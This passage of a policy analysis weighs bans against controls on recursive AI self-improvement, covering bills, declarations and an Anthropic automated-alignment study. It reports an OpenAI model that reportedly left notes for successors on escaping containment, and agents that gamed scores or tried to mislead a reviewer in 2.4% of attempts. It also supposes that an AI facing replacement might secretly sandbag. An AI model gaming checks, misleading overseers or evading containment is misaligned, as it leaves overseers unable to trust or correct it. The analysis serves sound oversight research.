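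### Bengio's ban and OpenAI's condition

Bengio went further in September and called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News. The outlet paraphrased him as arguing that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. A ban limited to such cases, unlike a ban on all fully autonomous self-improvement, would let a developer argue that it was exempt because its own oversight would hold.

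In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio proposed that nobody "should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm", but he did not mention self-improvement. Developers would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". They would also need licences and liability insurance, and would have to report security incidents. He compared these requirements with the rules for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

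Bengio's licensing system could restrict AI companies more than the ban on full autonomy. The ban would never apply to a company whose managers approve every training run, but the licensing experts could still refuse to let that company train its next model, whether people or an AI had designed it. The licensing requirement would also be very hard to meet. Bengio told the Council that the companies offer no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit. If he is right, licensing would work as a ban until the science improved, and the Venice safety case might do the same.

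OpenAI said that month that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, the target of Bengio's ban, until it could do so safely. According to BOL News, OpenAI also called for safety requirements and meaningful human control, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had not reached full autonomy. A rule against it would therefore not yet require either company to change its work. In this respect, OpenAI's statement resembles Principle 22, which laboratory leaders could sign in 2017 without changing theirs.

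Bengio and OpenAI differed mainly over who should decide. OpenAI left the decision partly to democratic choices it did not specify, while Bengio wanted independent experts to judge the evidence before training starts.

### Pacing and oversight instead of a ban

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Global Issues, he wanted companies to continue developing AI while taking the time to prevent agents from going rogue. He proposed outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies, and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Türk welcomed the essay but insisted that governments also had to regulate.

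A limit on pace and a limit on autonomy would restrict different laboratories. A limit on autonomy would allow nearly all the AI-assisted work behind the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, though a limit on pace could slow that work. A fully autonomous laboratory could comply with a limit on pace if it improved its models slowly. Amodei later proposed preventing full recursive self-improvement with a legal speed limit, a limit on pace intended to guard against loss of control.

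On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. No leader from the United States or China signed, although most leading AI developers are based in those two countries.

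The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

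The appeal does not name any activity to forbid or mention self-improvement. Testing before deployment might miss a model that a company uses only internally. The proposed institution could cover such a model if one of its thresholds concerned AI research, but crossing that threshold would lead to a meeting of states, and the appeal does not commit them to stop anything. Still, the 22 leaders wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international body, which went further than the voluntary White House accord eight days later.

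### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Sobel introduced his in London. It was still "forthcoming" then, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

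Neither that description nor Casar's phrase "instead of humans", from the press release carried by the Orlando Advocate, makes clear how much human involvement would make the work legal. The bill would leave most current research alone if one approval counts as human input, but it could forbid much of what Claude does at Anthropic if "instead of humans" covers any job an engineer used to do. Sanders and Casar did not mention self-improvement in their one-page summary of the bill. They listed subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would require. Neither the summary nor the press release specifies whether the halt on AI developing AI would be permanent or would end with the bill's temporary pause.

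The ban on superintelligence may affect the loop more, because the sponsors set a low threshold for superintelligence. The press release defines it as exceeding human abilities "across most domains". The summary also includes a system that can "match or exceed" them across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban that began at human level could apply before many rounds of self-improvement, which would reduce the main weakness of an outcome ban. It would also cause constant disputes, since people already disagree about whether the best models match humans at a broad range of tasks. The second part of the definition, a system capable of disempowering humanity, sets a much higher threshold.

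Once the agency had written its rules, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Approval at that stage would not cover internal use, but the sponsors also want the agency to monitor frontier AI throughout its lifecycle. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

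Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought a ban on developing superintelligence would be good "for the foreseeable future". The bill would make the ban permanent, but his statement is also consistent with a ban that scientists could later lift.

The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He was using the word in place of "artificial intelligence", so the remark may not show what he thinks of AI far beyond human ability, but he has resisted wider federal oversight. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

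### FLI's wording in 2017 and 2026

Principle 22 and the "No Reckless Architectures" principle both cover systems designed to self-improve or self-replicate. The 2017 participants wanted "strict safety and control measures" for such systems, whereas the 2026 principle bars developers from designing them.

The 2026 principle also drops the Asilomar text's limit to systems whose quality or quantity could increase rapidly. A spam filter that retrained itself every night on newly reported messages would arguably "autonomously self-improve", though the coalition surely did not mean to forbid it. But Asilomar's Principle 22 did not contain the word "autonomously", so its controls could apply to a fast loop that people still directed. The 2026 principle is stricter for the systems it covers, but it may miss human-directed loops, which are the kind companies are building.

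Under Asilomar Principle 16, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The 2026 declaration repeats this near the top, almost word for word. The 2017 principle set no limit on that choice, but the declaration forbids delegation that would let a system improve itself autonomously.

FLI changed its wording again within seven months. On 28 September, Brakel (2026) responded to the 22 leaders in *We must pressure AI companies*. He called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers had done the work to make it safe. He also wanted countries to invest at the same time in hardware to verify a future agreement that included China and the United States.

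This is milder than the March principle because it calls for a limit and would end when the research was done. But Brakel left out the word "autonomously". OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened yet, so if he meant only that, they would have nothing to limit immediately. His demand makes more sense if it includes the laboratory's loop, in which people still direct the work. On that reading, it would affect the companies now, while the March principle would affect them only if they removed people from the decisions. Brakel did not say how large a cut he wanted or who would judge when the research was good enough.

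FLI had clearly moved from strict controls to restriction, but its two texts of 2026 do not amount to one settled policy. Participants in FLI's conference agreed on the 2017 principle, a coalition ratified the March declaration, and only the September statement is FLI's alone. The move began before the incidents of 2026. In March 2025, Aguirre proposed forbidding systems that "autonomously self-improve", a phrase he used in a footnote. By September 2026, Brakel was citing "new incidents of increasing severity" as the reason for binding oversight. Those incidents were failures of containment, which justify tighter control of AI agents more directly than a limit on self-improvement.

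### The clauses from 2017 to 2026

The table below includes FLI's superintelligence statement and the draft treaty of 2025, which would restrict recursive self-improvement without naming it. It leaves out appeals that concern only testing or pacing, as well as companies' own capability thresholds. The entry for Sobel's bill uses ControlAI's draft.

| Text | What does it cover? | Which act does it restrict? | What exception exists? | What would lift it? | Who must obey? | Kind of rule |
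|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22, January 2017 | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly | None in particular | None needed | Nothing stated | Nobody | Control measures |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | AI able to copy itself or build its equal | Developing or deploying it | Human approval and assistance | Nothing stated | Nobody until governments legislate | Conditional |
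| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Models that may be close to a red line | Developing or deploying them | A convincing safety case | Nothing stated | Nobody until governments legislate | Conditional |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | AI with a major role in improving AI | Using it for that work | Minor help | No expiry date | Nobody until governments legislate | Flat |
| Aguirre's footnote, March 2025 | Systems that can autonomously self-improve | Not specified | None | Nothing stated | Nobody until governments legislate | Flat |
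| Example from the Global Call, September 2025 | AI able to copy or significantly improve itself | Developing or deploying it | Human authorisation | Nothing stated | Nobody until governments agree | Conditional |
| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Developing it | None | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody until governments legislate | Conditional |
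| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that makes general AI stronger or cheaper to train | Training and research | Approved runs and monitored research | AI development no longer catastrophically dangerous | States that join, and their developers | Part flat, part conditional |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Systems that can autonomously self-improve | Designing them | None | Nothing stated | Nobody | Flat |
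| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, July 2026 | Fully automated self-improvement | Starting or permitting it | Means to monitor and halt it | Nothing stated | Nobody | Conditional |
| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | AI research in which AI has material autonomy | Intentionally doing it | Human approval before each material stage | No expiry date | Everyone in the UK, if it passes | Conditional |
| Bengio's call, September 2026, as reported by BOL News | Fully autonomous self-improvement | AI developing its successors | None reported | Nothing reported | Nobody until governments legislate | Flat or conditional |
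| OpenAI's position, September 2026 | Fully autonomous self-improvement | Pursuing it | None | Safety and democratic choice | OpenAI, voluntarily | Conditional |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | AI that develops new AI instead of humans | Not specified by the sponsors | None described | Not specified by the sponsors | Everyone in the US, if it passes | Unclear |
| Türk's paper and Brakel's statement, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Companies' use of it | Use within the limit | Research that makes it safe | Nobody | Temporary limit |

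Three of the 15 entries clearly propose unconditional prohibitions: *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's footnote and the Pro-Human declaration. Bengio's call may be a fourth. The draft treaty would ban some kinds of research outright and allow others under supervision. Seven entries propose conditional prohibitions.

Aguirre's footnote and the Pro-Human declaration apply only to systems that can improve themselves autonomously, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they have not built. Of the three unconditional prohibitions, only *A Narrow Path* would clearly forbid the research that AI companies already do with their models. ControlAI replaced that prohibition with a conditional one when it drafted its British bill.

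## Whether a ban is better justified than controls

The case for a ban instead of controls rests on five premises, which campaigners have combined in different ways:

1. Nobody has a method for showing that a self-improving system is safe.
2. Outside review takes longer than the loop takes to produce the next model.
3. Companies give up voluntary controls when competition makes them expensive.
4. A simple line is easier for countries to agree on, and for the public to stigmatise, than a list of technical conditions.
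5. The line has to come before superintelligence, because no rule would work afterwards.

A reader could accept all five and still reject a flat prohibition, since a strict licensing law might meet the same concerns.

### Proof of safety

Senior people at AI companies concede the first premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no established plan for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. The Japanese trade site @IT quotes him in *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026). National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that another company, which it does not name, has admitted it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

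But nobody can prove that a model designed by people is safe either, so the lack of proof alone would justify licensing every frontier model, as Bengio proposes. A special rule for self-improvement requires a reason to think that AI-led development is riskier.

One reason is that faults could accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of a serious fault that its developers miss. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18% after ten generations and 64% after 50. A laboratory that takes years to build ten generations may discover the fault in ordinary use, whereas one that takes a few months may not.

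The other reason is that the designer might be the source of the fault. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, points out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An intruder who took over one of these agents could subtly influence later systems. An agent might also do this without an intruder. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, mentions an OpenAI model that reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape containment. The location and contents of the notes are still unclear.

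Both reasons are strongest when no person examines the successor before it takes over, so they support a rule against full autonomy much better than a rule against using AI in research.

### Review time

If outside experts need six weeks to examine a new model and a company produces one every six months, the review takes about a quarter of the cycle. If AI-led research shortens the cycle to six weeks, the next model is ready when the review of the last one ends. With a three-week cycle, the company would be two models ahead by then. Six weeks is not a pessimistic assumption, since METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its research.

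Whether the loop will become that fast is uncertain. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the time software takes to double in quality would fall below six weeks after about 14 months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, in which progress becomes two to 20 times faster. At 20 times the pace, a six-month cycle would last nine days. If the loop levels off instead, a six-week review may never take more than a modest share of the cycle.

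A fast loop can get ahead of a review only if the company doesn't have to wait for the review to finish. A compulsory six-week wait, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, would slow a fast loop more than a slow one. A company that had to stop for six weeks after each model could complete at most eight models a year, however fast its automated researchers worked.

The wait has two weaknesses. A company could save up improvements for its next model, so reviewers would see fewer models with larger jumps between them. The company would also have a growing reason to press for a shorter review. Reviewers could work faster by using AI, but they would then need to know that the AI was reliable, which brings back the first premise.

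### Competition

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is good evidence for the third premise. The pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes accept a disadvantage, but each company decided when to stop and when to resume.

Developers find it easier to keep controls that mainly restrict other developers. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much Claude would help with frontier model development, including training infrastructure and chip design, while its own staff went on using Claude to build its successors. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that recent models could accelerate their own development. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that the new limits avoided helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

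The premise strongly supports law over voluntary promises, but it doesn't favor a ban over controls, because a law requiring a six-week review would bind competitors in the same country just as well as a ban would.

### A simple line

A simple rule only helps if people agree on what it covers, and for AI-assisted research they don't. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some experts saw automated research as a possible source of major strategic surprise, while others considered it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

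Opponents and supporters of a ban agree more about full autonomy. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee giving personal views, opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI but supports laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A limit that both sides accept is a promising basis for an agreement. But they give up little by accepting it at the moment because, as Sarma and colleagues found, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

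Stigma also depends on somebody noticing the offence. A chemical attack has victims, but outsiders see no change when a manager stops reading the proposals that AI agents submit. There is not much stigma to build on either, since Fist and colleagues note that several frontier companies are openly trying to automate their research.

### Before superintelligence

The fifth premise is hard to dispute if superintelligence could evade any control people placed on it. Self-improvement might also produce kinds of AI for which present safety tests are useless, according to *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

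The faster AI progresses, the earlier governments have to set a limit. If a government needs a year to pass a law and start enforcing it, it must begin at least a year before the danger. At twice the old pace, which is roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, AI would advance as much in that year as it used to in two, and at ten times the old pace, as much as it used to in ten. This is a good reason to legislate early, but not necessarily to ban self-improvement. A limit on computing power would also take effect before superintelligence, and regulators could measure compliance with it more easily.

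### Flat or conditional

The premise about proof supports only a conditional prohibition, because the reason for the rule would disappear if somebody found a reliable method of proof. The premise about review time supports a mandatory waiting period. The premises about competition and superintelligence support passing a binding law early, but they don't favor either of the two kinds of prohibition.

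Stigma is the only argument that directly favours a total ban, because it is difficult to treat recursive self-improvement as shameful once officials have approved some projects.

Competition and the lack of proof are together another argument for a flat ban. A regulator that can approve projects will face pressure to do so from companies with a great deal of money at stake. If nobody knows how to prove safety, its officials will also have no agreed standard for turning down a confident company. A flat ban spares them a judgement they aren't equipped to make. But it stays in force after the science improves unless legislators repeal it. FLI's superintelligence statement offers a compromise that doesn't allow approval of individual projects but sets a condition for lifting the ban for everyone.

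How much a ban would disrupt depends on what it covers. Banning fully autonomous AI research would disrupt little today, but banning AI-led research under human direction would stop work that companies do every day, including work on safety. The argument for this broader ban is also weaker, because people can still inspect each generation of AI.

### Where routine work ends

A ban on AI improving AI has to distinguish routine uses, such as writing code and grading other models' answers, from the work it is meant to stop. Critics found this to be the main difficulty with *A Narrow Path*.

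The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, began a project on recursive self-improvement in 2026. FLI supports the project, according to IST's *IST Launches RSI Initiative*. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs IST's research on AI security, asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

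The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code, the improvement makes it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements, so that the gains compound.

Two other classifications put more weight on what people do. @IT describes three stages, which correspond to assistance, automation under human direction and full autonomy. Hyperdimensional calls recursion weak when a technology is used to make better versions of itself, as iron tools were used in making iron, and strong when the technology plans and develops its successor autonomously.

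Applied to four laboratory practices, the three classifications give different results:

| Practice | The institute's definition | @IT's stage | Hyperdimensional's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks a model for training code and checks it | Probably not met, since the engineer is making the improvement | First | Weak |
| A model makes training data for its successor and grades its answers | Met if the successor is clearly better and takes over the job | First, or second if the process runs unattended | Weak |
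| An agent rewrites the tools and instructions around its own model, tests them and repeats | Met if the gains are large and continue | Second | Unclear |
| Agents run the research and design the next model, and a manager approves the training run | Met if the next model does the same | Second | Weak if the manager really decides, strong if approval is a formality |

The second practice is routine, yet it can meet the institute's definition because the definition does not mention human involvement. Such a broad definition is reasonable for the institute's aim of deciding what to monitor, but too broad for deciding what to forbid. Adding "without human approval" would exempt the second practice, but also the fourth, which most worries supporters of a ban.

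The third practice, recursive self-improvement of a model's "scaffolding", may involve no training run for anyone to approve, because the underlying model doesn't change. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this practice as already happening with coding agents.

Supporters of a ban can reply that many good laws, such as speed limits, draw an arbitrary line through a gradual change. A rule could, for example, forbid a large training run if more than half of the experimental computing behind it went to experiments that AI had designed. Lawyers would argue over borderline experiments, but a company that had automated nearly all its research would clearly be over the line. The objection about line-drawing is therefore stronger against a rule with no threshold, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, than against a ban that sets one. To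 enforce a threshold, regulators would still need reliable figures on how much of the computing went to AI-designed experiments.

### What an inspector could see

Companies keep many of the records that an inspector would need. Fist and colleagues list information that would reveal how far a company has automated its research:

- how the number of human researchers and the use of AI for research change over time
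- how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people
- which tasks the company delegates, and how often a person reviews each kind or steps in
- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones

An inspector could add up the times in the approval log. If a manager approved 50 proposals in an hour, the approvals were probably a formality. The inspector could also ask the manager to explain a few of the approvals.

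Outsiders now get very little of this information. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. That last figure may be impossible to establish even with full access, because a researcher can get an idea from a chatbot, rewrite it and record it as their own.

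Monitoring from outside the company is harder still. A power meter at a data centre can help distinguish training, which uses more electricity and has large coordinated peaks, from running a finished model. But automated researchers are also finished models being run, so their electricity use could look much like that of a model serving customers. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work, as under the draft treaty. A trusted AI system could also read the company's confidential records, report only whether it found a breach, and then have its memory wiped. However, the company might plant text designed to mislead it. None of these methods is mature, and Fist and colleagues estimate that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on such verification.

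Compliance with a broad ban would be easier to check than compliance with a narrow one. If the law forbade any use of AI agents in model development, inspectors could prove a breach by finding agents in use. A ban on full autonomy alone would require them to judge whether the people in charge were really making the decisions. The arguments for the narrower ban are better, but a company could more easily fake compliance with it.

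Employees would often know whether their company was complying. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for employees who report dangers to public safety. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require reports on internal models that show, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate AI research. Both bills would help enforce either controls or a ban.

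### Safety research that a ban would stop

Companies already use AI to monitor other models, strengthen their security and study how to align future systems. Hyperdimensional argues that making AI safe would be much harder without AI as a tool, and perhaps impossible.

The best evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It tested automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 on ten faults, including deception, flattery, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

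Several benchmarks measured each fault. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

(new result − original result) / (best possible result − original result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that scored 0.6 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get no credit, although its ordinary average would be 0.4. This discouraged tricks that worked on only one test. A method was also disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

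For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On the seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person about $150, so the agents could try far more methods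 for the same money.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Here an AI was helping to build a system more capable than itself in order to make that system safer. *A Narrow Path* would forbid this. ControlAI's draft bill would allow it if a person approved every material stage. If each attempt counted as a stage, someone would have to approve one about every 70 minutes, day and night.

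#### Errors that nobody notices

These results cover faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research lacks such measures and is hard for people to supervise. Even if AI agents were not sabotaging the work, their research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither the agents nor people noticed. A laboratory would then wrongly become confident that its next model was safe.

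Monitoring caught some agents at Anthropic cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitor missed.

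Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability when faults appear only after days of work, because each test then takes much longer. More automation could therefore speed up both and still widen the gap between what models can do and what researchers can make safe.

#### An exemption for safety

A ban could exempt safety research, but the set-up used for that research could also improve a model's abilities if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics. An exemption would have to specify which benchmarks the work may target and how much training it may use, as well as its stated purpose. Anthropic's study shows that this is feasible for at least some research, because its benchmarks and training budget were fixed in advance and an inspector could have checked both.

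A limit on computing power would avoid the problem in this case. If the chip performed 10^15 operations per second, 30 minutes of training would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. All 1,601 attempts would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the 2025 draft treaty's approval threshold for a single run. The loss of safety work is therefore a strong objection to a ban on AI-led research but a much weaker one to a limit on large training runs.

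### Countries that refuse to sign

If one country bans AI-led research and another does not, the second may take the lead, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Fist and colleagues accept that rules enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

This is also an argument against controls that take time. A company six months ahead of its closest rival could wait through four six-week reviews before losing its lead, if the rival didn't slow down. Those four reviews would cover two years of new models if the company finished one every six months, but less than a year if it finished one every six weeks. A company could therefore review its models unilaterally for a while, but a fast self-improvement loop would use up its lead sooner.

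The usual answer is that a treaty must bind both the United States and China, where most leading developers are. The 2025 draft treaty takes this approach. @IT also links to an account of another report, *AI 2040: Plan A*, under a headline saying that avoiding catastrophe requires a US–China agreement. A treaty would remove the disadvantage only if each side could check that the other was complying. Fist and colleagues suggest that nuclear arms control depended on such checks, and that with today's technology an AI agreement would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

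Whether governments keep a treaty depends as much on what they believe about safety as on inspections. A government that expects to control whatever its companies build gains by cheating, while one that expects nobody could control the result has its own reasons to stop, because winning the race would bring no advantage. Evidence that nobody could control the result would therefore make a treaty easier to keep as well as easier to justify. But governments may disagree about the evidence, and one that thinks its own engineers are better than everyone else's will still be tempted to cheat.

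The race argument is strong against a permanent ban in one country, but weaker against a treaty or a national rule that takes effect only after comparable countries adopt it. It gives no reason to permit full autonomy unless removing people from decisions brings a large speed advantage.

### Whether capable AI would improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions whether the danger is as likely as most accounts assume. He accepts the standard argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would threaten people, and argues that it would threaten a less capable AI for the same reasons.

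An AI whose goal is to make paper clips might build a more powerful system to collect steel, only for the new system to dismantle the hardware on which the first one runs. Giving both systems the goal of making paper clips may not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the more capable system has a reason to eliminate its maker as a rival for materials. The first AI could try to make both systems serve exactly the same goal, but it would still face the alignment problem that people face.

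Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself but cannot see the danger may go ahead. One that sees the danger but cannot yet prevent it would hold back. One that has solved alignment may go ahead, because its successor would share its goals. Salib thinks AI is likely to see the risk before it can solve alignment, because roughly human intelligence has been enough for the first but not the second. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can. He therefore predicts that progress will pause near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

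That qualification limits the argument's force against a ban. In the laboratory's loop, people decide to build the next model and tell AI systems to help. Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model because researchers had assigned it the task. Salib might answer that today's models do not pursue lasting goals of their own and so have nothing to protect. But then his argument gives no reason to expect safety while companies are automating their research. An AI that did object to being replaced might secretly do its work badly, which would slow the loop but would not be a reassuring form of safety.

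An OpenAI model reportedly left notes for future models, which also fits poorly with the idea that AI will treat its successors as rivals, though one unclear incident is weak evidence. Salib's argument is more relevant to an AI that escapes and decides for itself whether to improve. If he is right, the part of the Beijing red line on unrequested self-improvement is less urgent than its supporters believe. He does not oppose regulation, and wants more attention to other dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

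Others doubt the need for a ban because they expect the self-improvement loop to be weak. Naam estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A loop that weak would not cause a runaway explosion, but a faulty model could still pass its faults to the next one, even at an ordinary pace of progress.

### The Institute for Progress's alternative

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. They did not define "pace" precisely. In August, Fist and colleagues responded with the most developed proposal for an option between ordinary controls and a ban.

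Under their if-then framework, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing models to wider use or doing research that made further automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

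Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds but do not propose any figures. The examples include a model improving too much within a given time, an AI finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and misaligned systems causing a certain amount of damage.

One proposal sets five criteria for policies adopted now. A policy should focus on serious and irreversible harm, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. It should not systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused. A flat ban on AI-led research would do badly on the test of being worthwhile if the risks are small, since it would have large drawbacks even if self-improvement never accelerated.

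Their 23 recommendations are mostly preparations. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside the companies. A consortium of government and industry would develop verification technology and build a data centre whose work outsiders could check. The United States would also use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, welcomed the plan in *Import AI 468* and compared the present situation to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments.

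The framework's main strength is that people can support it without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Those who expect self-improvement to level off can accept a threshold they think research will never cross, and those who expect an explosion get a response prepared in advance. The framework also protects safety research like that in Anthropic's study, which a broad ban would stop.

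The proposal by Fist and colleagues is weakest on how to respond when AI crosses a threshold. The government would consider moving resources, but the proposal does not ask it or the companies to commit to any particular response. If officials deliberated for six months while the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, AI could handle tasks nearly three times as long by the time they decided. Some of the suggested thresholds would also come too late, such as the ability to break common encryption, since an AI that can do that is already dangerous.

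Incentives may not be enough either. A company that believes the next model will decide the race could refuse the money and continue. Wider use of existing models also brings in revenue, which the company could spend on more chips for research. The third premise therefore applies to this framework almost as much as to the companies' own policies.

A law could fix this by setting the thresholds early and requiring any company that crossed one to stop the relevant research until independent reviewers approved it. The framework would then be a conditional ban above the threshold. For research that people still direct, this is better justified than a flat ban because it addresses the premises about review time and competition while leaving most safety work alone. A flat ban is easier to justify for fully autonomous research, because it would stop little current research. Both rules would require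 inspectors with access to the companies' internal records, so the preparations that Fist and colleagues recommend are as useful to supporters of a ban as to its opponents.
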